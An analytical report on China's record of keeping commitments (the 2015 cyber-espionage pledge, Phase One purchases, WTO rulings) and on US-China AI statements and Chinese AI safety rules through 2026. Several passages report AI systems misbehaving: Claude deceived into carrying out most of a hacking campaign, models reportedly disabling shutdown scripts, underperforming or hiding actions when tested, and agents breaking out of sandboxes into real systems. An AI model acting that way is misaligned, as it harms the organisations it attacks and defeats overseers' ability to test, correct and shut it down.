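The best public figures on what happened next come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covers 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. They were carried out by 72 groups that FireEye suspected were based in China or working for Chinese interests. FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers concluded that China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

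But the decline in intrusions began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid an embarrassing discovery during the trip. The pledge can't have caused the initial decline, though it may have kept intrusions down afterward.

American pressure is one possible cause of the decline, which started around the time of the May 2014 indictments. Public reports had also been exposing Chinese hacking units since early 2013. If pressure was the cause, China was responding more to the threat of punishment than to its own promise. That would still be somewhat encouraging for an AI agreement, as long as breaking it also carried a threat of punishment.

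Xi was also reorganising the Chinese military and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own purposes, which may have included hacking for money. Segal and Laskai point to the Strategic Support Force, a new branch that absorbed the army's hacking units, but Xi created it on the last day of 2015, so it can't explain a decline that began in 2014. The crackdown on corruption fits the dates better.

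The hackers may instead have gotten better at hiding. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may already have been planning to move this work from the army, whose hackers were easy to spot, to the more skilled Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. It could then have offered Washington a change it was going to make anyway. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, so its data would look the same whether the hackers had stopped or become harder to detect.

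I would expect some mixture of these, but better hiding probably doesn't explain most of the fall.

Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said in November 2018 that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, according to the South China Morning Post. The NSA sees far more than any one security company, and Joyce had no reason to flatter China, because he was accusing it of breaking the pledge at the time.

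The hacking didn't stop completely either. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups got into four companies that make semiconductors or chemicals used to make them, though FireEye didn't see them take anything. Another group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Navigation software is useful to both airlines and missile designers, and FireEye says such thefts are difficult to classify without knowing who used the data.

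### The accusations of 2018

In November 2017 US prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the satellite-navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. A year later Joyce said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the pledge and that its behaviour had eroded over the previous year. According to Bloomberg, he attributed the renewed hacking to people based in China and only "sometimes" to the government. The pledge covers private hackers only if the government knowingly supports them.

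The most serious case came in December 2018, when prosecutors charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking for a group known as APT10 in association with the Ministry of State Security's bureau in Tianjin. The group allegedly broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach clients in at least a dozen countries. The hacking lasted more than a decade and continued into 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*. If that is right, the group doesn't seem to have stopped hacking because of the pledge.

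Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that this conduct violated China's commitment. As evidence of a commercial motive, he pointed out that many of the victims worked in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan promotes. This suggests a commercial motive but doesn't prove one, since several of those industries also matter to the military. Stronger evidence is that the victims also included companies in packaging, mining and consumer electronics, and it is hard to see what national security purpose hacking them would serve. The two men have not stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence, but it seems more likely than not that China was breaking the pledge by then.

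McClatchy (2018) suggested that the hacking resumed because of new trade tensions with the United States and the end of the military reorganisation. Segal and Laskai also think trade may have mattered. By 2018 the Trump administration was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods and blocking Chinese investment, so Beijing may have felt it had little left to gain by holding back. China had treated its missile promises in a similar way after the United States sold fighters to Taiwan.

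### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, the American AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude to break into other organisations' networks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, the company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The hackers had convinced Claude that it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into roughly four.

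Dodge and Hochberg contrast the campaign with China's proposal, a few months earlier, to lead the world in governing AI. The contrast is awkward for Beijing, but it doesn't show that China broke a promise. The 2015 pledge doesn't cover spying on government agencies. Stealing a chemical manufacturer's formulas to help a Chinese competitor would clearly breach it, but searching the same company's files for military contracts would not. Because the pledge is about the purpose of the theft, using an AI model to carry it out makes no difference. Without evidence of what the hackers wanted and who received the stolen data, the campaign is a possible violation.

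Similar spying has continued. The security company CrowdStrike reported that technology was the most heavily targeted sector in the year to March 2026 and that campaigns it attributed to China matched Beijing's strategic priorities (Mediafax, *Inteligența artificială, noul front al spionajului*). The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the report and said China opposes hacking. Washington reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with Beijing at the September 2026 summit (Stan, 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*).

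### The Phase One purchases

The "Phase One" trade deal, signed in January 2020, paused the trade war that had begun in 2018. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American farm products, energy, manufactured goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at the 2017 rate.

Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked the purchases month by month and found that China bought just under 60% of the promised total. That was less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion. China came closest to its target on farm products, at over 80%, and did much worse on energy.

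The pandemic explains part of the gap. Chinese tourists and students stopped travelling to the United States, where their spending counted towards the services target. But China's total imports recovered quickly and were well above their 2019 level by 2021, so weak Chinese demand can't explain most of the shortfall in goods. Some problems predated the pandemic. Airlines had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019, and both countries kept most of their trade-war tariffs. Bown also thought the targets were unrealistic from the start.

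China did better on clauses that required it to change its rules. In October 2020 the Trump administration reported that China had carried out at least 50 of 57 technical commitments on farm trade, such as approving more American plants to export meat. China also lifted limits on foreign ownership of some financial firms. Officials could make these changes themselves. Meeting the purchase targets, however, required thousands of buyers to choose American products, although state companies buy much of China's grain and energy.

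The deal had no neutral judge. If talks between officials failed, the side with the complaint could impose a penalty such as tariffs. If the other side thought the penalty was in bad faith, its remedy was to leave the deal. The United States never used this procedure to punish the missed purchases. It did not open a formal investigation into China's compliance until October 2025, almost four years after the deadline.

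### China at the World Trade Organization

Critics make a broader charge about the World Trade Organization (WTO), which China joined in 2001. The US government complains every year that China subsidises its industries and favours state companies in ways that defeat the purpose of joining. Dodge and Hochberg make a similar charge, and the concrete example they cite is an article about the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment.

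China's record in formal WTO disputes is better than this suggests. In a 2018 study for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu found that in nearly every completed case China had taken some step to open its market. But China can be very slow to comply. A WTO panel ruled in 2012 that it was discriminating against foreign payment-card companies, but American Express didn't get approval to process payments in China's currency until 2020. Many of the practices critics object to most, such as informal pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology, also leave little written evidence to bring before a panel.

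So China tends to comply, though late and narrowly, when a neutral body rules that a specific measure breaks a specific rule. A neutral body could make such rulings if an AI agreement set a numerical limit on training, but eight years would be too long to wait for China to comply.

### Threats, deadlines and checking

The threat of sanctions probably did more to restrain Chinese hacking than the wording of the pledge. But a threat works only if the other side can avoid the penalty by behaving well. Once the United States was imposing tariffs over trade and investment anyway, China had less reason to hold back on hacking. The penalties for breaking an AI agreement would likewise need to be separate from other disputes, such as those over Taiwan or steel, so that China could avoid them by complying.

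The pledge was also hard to enforce because whether a hack violated it depended on the motive. A cap on computing power would avoid that problem, but even a commitment with a clear number can go unenforced. Public customs statistics showed that China was far behind on its Phase One purchases by the end of the first year, yet Washington imposed no penalty. This supports Durns's doubt that American politicians would act on a violation they had found. An AI agreement could make enforcement more likely by specifying the response in advance, for example by releasing the other side from its limits after a set number of days.

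The two-year deadline made the purchases harder to enforce, since China could fall behind and still say it would catch up. A limit on AI training applies every day, so a country that exceeds it can't make up for it later. China can also comply with such a limit by not training beyond it, whereas the trade deal required it to find buyers for hundreds of billions of dollars of goods during a pandemic. The missed purchases are therefore weaker evidence that China would cheat on an AI agreement than the renewed hacking, which Beijing could have avoided by not targeting American companies.

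## What China has agreed with the United States on AI

China and the United States have made several joint or parallel statements about AI since 2023, but none limits what either country may build. The statements commit the two governments to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. China therefore has no record of keeping or breaking an agreement to limit AI. Its dealings with Washington are still useful evidence of which promises it will make and what each government thinks about slowing down.

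### From Bletchley to Geneva

In November 2023, China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. It concerns risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biotechnology and misinformation, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The declaration only expresses shared concern and doesn't cap training, so a country can build a larger model without violating it.

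Later that month President Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI. The White House said the talks would address "the risks of advanced AI systems". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer and only listed AI among the subjects, such as counter-narcotics, on which the governments should cooperate.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. McGuire says the Americans sent leading technical experts, who outlined the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives much the same account.

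The official lists of participants suggest this is a little too simple. According to The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Chinese delegation also included the science ministry, the industry and information technology ministry, the state planning agency and the internet regulator. But a foreign ministry official, Yang Tao, led it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the agencies that usually handle technical AI negotiations played only a supporting role. As a former Biden official, McGuire may also know who did the talking, which the lists don't show.

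The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in its own account, translated by Geopolitechs, that China took a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Geneva was an obvious place to raise them because the US Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules, had sent people there. The ministry also said that both sides presented their views on AI's risks, and that China wanted the United Nations to lead the governance of AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no project.

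### Human control of nuclear weapons

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons (The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024)). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). According to Dawn, an official Chinese summary also affirmed the need for human control, so both governments put this in writing, though in separate documents.

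AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the Geneva talks produced this statement. If that is right, the talks achieved more than McGuire's account suggests.

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still interpret radar data or recommend a strike, as long as a person gave the order. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and proposes that the two countries agree on more detailed red lines. Xi probably gave up little by making the promise, because few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command software.

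### The meetings of 2026

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Geopolitechs pointed out that the White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was keener and said the two governments would use the talks to look for ways to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

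Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They began in September, about four months later, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). McGuire had advised the administration to keep export controls out of any AI dialogue, which is harder when the same meeting covers tariffs.

Xi visited Washington later that month, and both governments published what they had agreed on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two texts, which match almost word for word. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House text says the next exchange will be "by November", while the Chinese text says "in November". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the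 technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI. These differences are harmless, but a similar disagreement over what counts as a training run would be harmful.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear how serious an incident must be for the channel to be used, or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal in June, and it is hard to say whether Washington would have to report something like that to Beijing. In mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

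Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be more useful than another exchange of views, because an agreement whose rules depended on a model's abilities would need tests that both sides accepted.

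Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi made the broader and vaguer statement that the countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

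Bessent also gave two versions of the promise in the same interview. The second was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version seems to forbid a drone that chooses its own targets, but the second would allow one if a person had ordered the operation.

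Neither military seems to be preparing for the stricter version. In September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He wants the two countries to define which decisions humans must make, because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

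The table sets out what each promise requires and whether the other country could see a breach.

| Date | Promise | Form | What it requires | Could the other side see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Written text with many signatories | Nothing specific | There is little to breach |
| November 2023 | Talks on AI | Separate written accounts | A meeting | Yes |
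| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | Separate written accounts | A person decides on nuclear use | Almost certainly not |
| May 2026 | Government dialogue on AI | Chinese announcement and American interviews | A meeting | Yes |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Separate, nearly identical texts | A meeting and a working channel | A missed meeting, yes. A withheld warning, only if news of the incident got out some other way |
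| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account | Unclear | Almost certainly not |

The promises that China and the United States can check require little more than attending meetings. China attended the talks in Geneva and the trade round in September, but this is little evidence of whether it would keep a promise that required it to give up something important. Neither country can check whether the other is keeping the more serious promises, which are about weapons.

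Xi and Trump were due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They will have to divide their attention there between AI and a dispute over chips and minerals. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and a trade truce faces a deadline in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

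### Beijing's answer to the call for pacing

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing AI development, and that weekend Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to work together to slow it. Amodei urged the United States to seek limits jointly with China. He also called China an authoritarian state that might abuse AI and said it should not become the dominant AI power.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded on 14 September by accusing the American executives of spreading stories about a Chinese threat and provoking confrontation, according to the Russian news site The Insider, which cited a Washington Post report. A column in Global Times, a state newspaper, called the proposal part of a Cold War playbook. It argued that the companies really wanted to preserve American dominance by slowing Chinese AI through technical barriers and control of the rules.

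China's minister of state security published an article the same weekend as Amodei's proposal, in a magazine run by the internet regulator. He accused "some countries" of using national security as an excuse to deny others advanced technology. His quoted words are about export controls, though the Post's report treats them as an attack on pacing. The article is weak evidence of what he thinks about slowing down, because he may well have written it before the proposal appeared.

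The ministry and Global Times both objected to who was proposing the limits and why. They do not appear to have argued that AI needs no limits, or that China would refuse limits that applied equally to both countries. Ten days later Xi told Trump that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", and China then agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel.

Chinese scholars have described terms they would find acceptable, though they don't speak for the government. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said in May that cooperation must be reciprocal, limited to high-risk problems and open to developing countries. She wants the two sides to exchange incident reports and methods of testing models, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance rules that the United States wrote alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a "sweeping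 cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow technical exchanges and joint exercises.

These views fit the idea that Beijing rejected restraint on American terms, but they don't show that it would accept a strict limit on fair terms. Neither Cai nor Xiao proposed a cap on training or a pause. Cai also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI or open-source models, and that objection might apply to a cap on large training runs. A government that wanted to catch up could use the demand for equal treatment to put off an agreement indefinitely.

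In September, China rejected an appeal to slow down from the heads of foreign companies, one of whom had just said that China must not win. Sacks says China has "already rejected" slowing down, but the US government had not offered it a limit that applied equally to both countries. Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown on the same day as the Chinese foreign ministry.

### Washington's own position

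Trump called the fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" intended to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Chinese leaders and state media meanwhile called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" intended to help the United States. At least one government was wrong, because a slowdown could not have given each country an advantage over the other. Each seems to have assumed that the other would not really slow down, or would lose less if it did.

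At the Shenzhen summit, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle" AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). After the summit, he told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He may mean that he would accept a bargain with Xi but not a global regulator. He would then still disagree with Beijing, which since the Geneva talks has wanted the United Nations to lead.

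The administration's actions have been more consistent. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said after the summit that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

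The chip rules restrict China's AI development without requiring American companies to slow down. They may be sensible while there is no agreement, but they also make it easier for Beijing to believe that a call for restraint is another way to keep China behind. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators similarly argued that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls anyway, according to Asia Times (2026). Washington did tighten them within two months.

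Some members of Congress want a much stronger agreement than the administration has sought. On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen asked Trump to negotiate common rules with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced models. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development (IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026)). They wanted the two governments to work out technical ways of checking compliance, and cited US nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as a precedent.

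The letter shows that a restraint agreement has some support in Washington, but 17 senators are far fewer than the 67 needed to approve a treaty if every senator votes. Chuck Schumer, their party's leader in the Senate, was meanwhile pressing Trump for tighter limits on chip sales to China. A government can restrict chips while it negotiates, but Beijing would probably want the chip rules eased as part of any deal.

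Neither government has publicly proposed a binding limit on frontier AI to the other, so we can't infer from the record whether China would refuse one. The lack of a US proposal is also evidence against the assumption that the United States is ready to restrain itself and that China is the only obstacle.

### The dispute over distillation

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. A company can gain some of a stronger model's abilities this way without repeating all the research behind them.

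Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science, wrote in a memo before the May visit that Chinese entities were stealing American companies' most advanced AI through "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). McGuire accuses the Chinese government itself, listing "distillation attacks" alongside chip smuggling as part of its campaign to steal American technology. But McGuire's article gives no evidence that the government directed the copying.

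Distillation does not break any of the AI promises in the table, because none of them covers copying. American AI companies generally forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model, so a Chinese company that does this may be breaking a contract, but the Chinese government is not a party to that contract.

The closest relevant promise is the 2015 pledge against commercial hacking. Distillation could violate it only if the copying counted as theft and the Chinese government carried it out or knowingly supported it. Theft is easier to argue if a company used stolen accounts than if it paid for the answers. Without evidence of the government's role, accusations against Chinese companies do not establish that Beijing broke the pledge.

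Distillation would still matter to a restraint agreement. If both countries capped the size of training runs but did not restrict distillation, Chinese companies could use American models to improve their own while staying under the cap, and the American lead would shrink without any violation. The United States would probably want the agreement to ban distillation. It would have an unusual advantage in enforcing the ban, because the questions used for distillation pass through American companies' own computers. Those companies could look for suspicious patterns without inspections in China, though they would still have to work out who was behind the accounts.

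## China's AI safety statements and its rules at home

Chinese leaders have warned for years that AI could escape human control, and official guidance now describes how that might happen. But the binding rules mostly require companies to control what their chatbots tell the public, and don't limit how powerful a model a company may train. China has shown that it can make its AI companies obey, but it hasn't yet given up any AI capability for the sake of safety.

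### What Chinese leaders have said

Xi Jinping gave his most prominent warning about AI on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, so it had reason to pick encouraging quotations. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* notes that Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Washington has used national security to justify its chip controls.

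Other officials had said similar things earlier. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". His warning resembles the argument for a restraint agreement, but he wanted all countries to discuss the rules under the United Nations.

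In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". In its *Special Edition*, Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, found detailed safety proposals in the plan but thought it unclear how anyone would carry them out. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at that time. A year later 29 countries signed up as founding members of the organisation, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. It aims to close an "intelligence gap" for developing countries, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, so it may do more to spread AI than to restrain it.

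Speeches and new organisations cost Beijing little. What it asks of its own companies is a better test.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

On 14 September 2026, the standards committee TC260 published the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee worked under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and research institutes and companies helped write the text, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025) call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

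The 2024 version treated loss of control as a distant possibility. It said nobody could rule out that a future AI would copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come before this.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes what AI models have reportedly already done. Some changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better verdict. Some also broke out of an isolated test environment and into real systems while trying to raise their scores, which resembles what OpenAI's agents did in July to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to the preface, AI has begun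 to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and humans might become unable to predict and control its development.

The framework also makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. It lists export controls by "individual countries" among the safety risks, because these could cut off supplies of chips and software. An American negotiator might reasonably suspect that Beijing's idea of AI safety includes ending export controls on chips.

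Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the framework asks developers to check a model's safety during training. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) says companies are also supposed to build safety into every stage from design to retirement. They would assess themselves, a third party would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. The 2025 version gave developers examples of measures to take, such as keeping a way to restore an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025).

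But the framework is only guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in a state television interview that regulators could still use it to judge companies (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). That gives companies a reason to follow it, though regulators may not yet be able to tell whether they have. CNR reported that Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, admitted that China urgently needs better routine testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

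### What the binding rules cover

The main binding rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Zhao says companies may have to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. Afterwards they must police content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators may inspect the training data, how people labelled it, and the algorithms.

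Regulators can therefore look back at how a company trained a model, but only if the company offers a public service. This would be a poor basis for enforcing a limit on training, because a company could train a very powerful model for its own researchers without offering the public anything. Zhao also points out that releasing a model's *weights* (the numbers set in training) for anyone to download may not clearly count as a public service. The current rules don't give independent evaluators a right to watch training as it happens. American law doesn't either, although Amodei has proposed that it should.

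The rules have delayed Chinese companies' models. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. ChatGPT had come out the year before, and Chinese companies badly needed to catch up. The approvals worked like licences at first and have since become more like registration, but companies still have to run a set of tests and submit the results.

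Sheehan says the overwhelming majority of that work concerns content, because the party wants its internet censorship to cover AI. A model could refuse to answer every forbidden political question and still be able to break into a power company's network. The delays of 2023 are good evidence that Beijing will slow its own AI companies to protect its political control, but much weaker evidence that it would slow them over a danger such as autonomous hacking.

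Still, the government could use the same system for dangerous capabilities. It already has a procedure for collecting test results and officials who know the companies. Sheehan thinks this prepares China to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks about as smoothly as any country could.

Regulators have begun to address what AI systems can do. In May 2026 three government agencies issued a policy on *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and says users should keep the final decision, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. China has also started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Concordia's head, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world. Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, said in August that China was speeding up research into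 a broader AI law.

The details of the agent standard will matter more than the fact that it is mandatory. When regulators wrote binding rules for AI companions, they banned virtual partners for minors but dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. They might soften the agent standard in the same way.

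### Safety research and what companies publish

Chinese researchers are writing more about the dangers of advanced AI. Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, The Korea Times reported. The papers and preprints Concordia collects cover subjects such as *alignment* (getting a model to do what people intend), resistance to attack, and testing for dangerous abilities. Concordia has found less work on what happens inside the largest models.

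The count depends on which papers Concordia considers relevant, and some of the rise may reflect the growth of Chinese AI research in general. Universities can also publish many papers on loss of control without changing what any company does.

According to Concordia, only five of the ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results alongside any release over the past year, even though results for a single release were enough to be counted. The other five may have tested their models and kept the results private, so the figure is a better measure of how open developers are about testing than of how careful they are.

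Outsiders learn little more from the state's own tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from three Chinese companies in 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk, but anonymised most of the results it reported. CAICT has since extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

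Foreign tests suggest that Chinese models have some of the problems Framework 3.0 describes. In August, Kimi K3 got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. A Singapore laboratory also found early signs that Chinese models can recognise when they are being tested, according to the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

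Chinese companies have disclosed nothing as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) reviewed their technical papers. He found agents that had crashed a company's internal systems, but none that had broken through a properly secured sandbox. There may have been no such breakout, or the companies may not have disclosed it. A 2025 rule requires them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but doesn't require them to tell the public.

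Colville also describes how Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, published a list of software flaws its model had found. The list later disappeared from the company's website, which now says future findings will go through state databases. Under an AI agreement, Beijing might therefore learn of an accident quickly, but Washington could learn only what Beijing chose to pass on.

### Scientists who warn of losing control

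The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The Carnegie Endowment dates its launch to February 2025, while MIRI dates it to June. CnAISDA's Chinese name describes it as a research network, and CAICT is one of its members.

The association's leaders include some of the country's best-known scientists. One of them, Andrew Yao, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He has said that models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, and has called for attention to "existential risks". Another, Zeng Yi, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

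In July 2025, CAICT and several partners launched voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. These added frontier risks to a version from December 2024, according to ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). CAICT promised to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. Concordia's count of ten developers suggests that disclosure has been slow, though some of the ten may not have signed.

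There is some evidence that experts like these influence policy. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Sheehan said that various Chinese groups had raised safety issues and won some interest from the leadership. He thought the leaders were considering the subject but hadn't "made up their mind".

The order in which official wording appeared also suggests some influence. TC260 adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle in September 2025, ten months before Xi's speech. In the speech, Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", and Framework 3.0 repeated this list almost exactly two months later. Xi seems to have picked up the concern from the experts and passed it down as policy, though he may have got it elsewhere.

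Scientists such as Zeng are much more alarmed than the government appears to be. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful technology that standards and state oversight can contain. CAICT ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. If the government thinks it can manage the danger, it has less reason to accept a cap on training.

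### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can explain much of this without assuming that Beijing fears AI. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China is behind in AI and wants to slow the leader, and that it would also gain from helping to write the rules. McGuire also doubts that China would make strong promises on AI safety and keep them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

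China's diplomacy partly supports the sceptic's view. Its foreign ministry has submitted a paper on "digital sovereignty" to a UN body. This is the idea that every country should be free to choose its own digital technology, including much of what goes into AI. In *China's "Digital Sovereignty" Push Against US Tech; Anthropic's Safety Trap; Kimi-K3 Kerfuffle*, Colville asks which country's companies would benefit. TC260 also published Framework 3.0 in English, so it had foreign readers in mind when it listed export controls as a safety risk.

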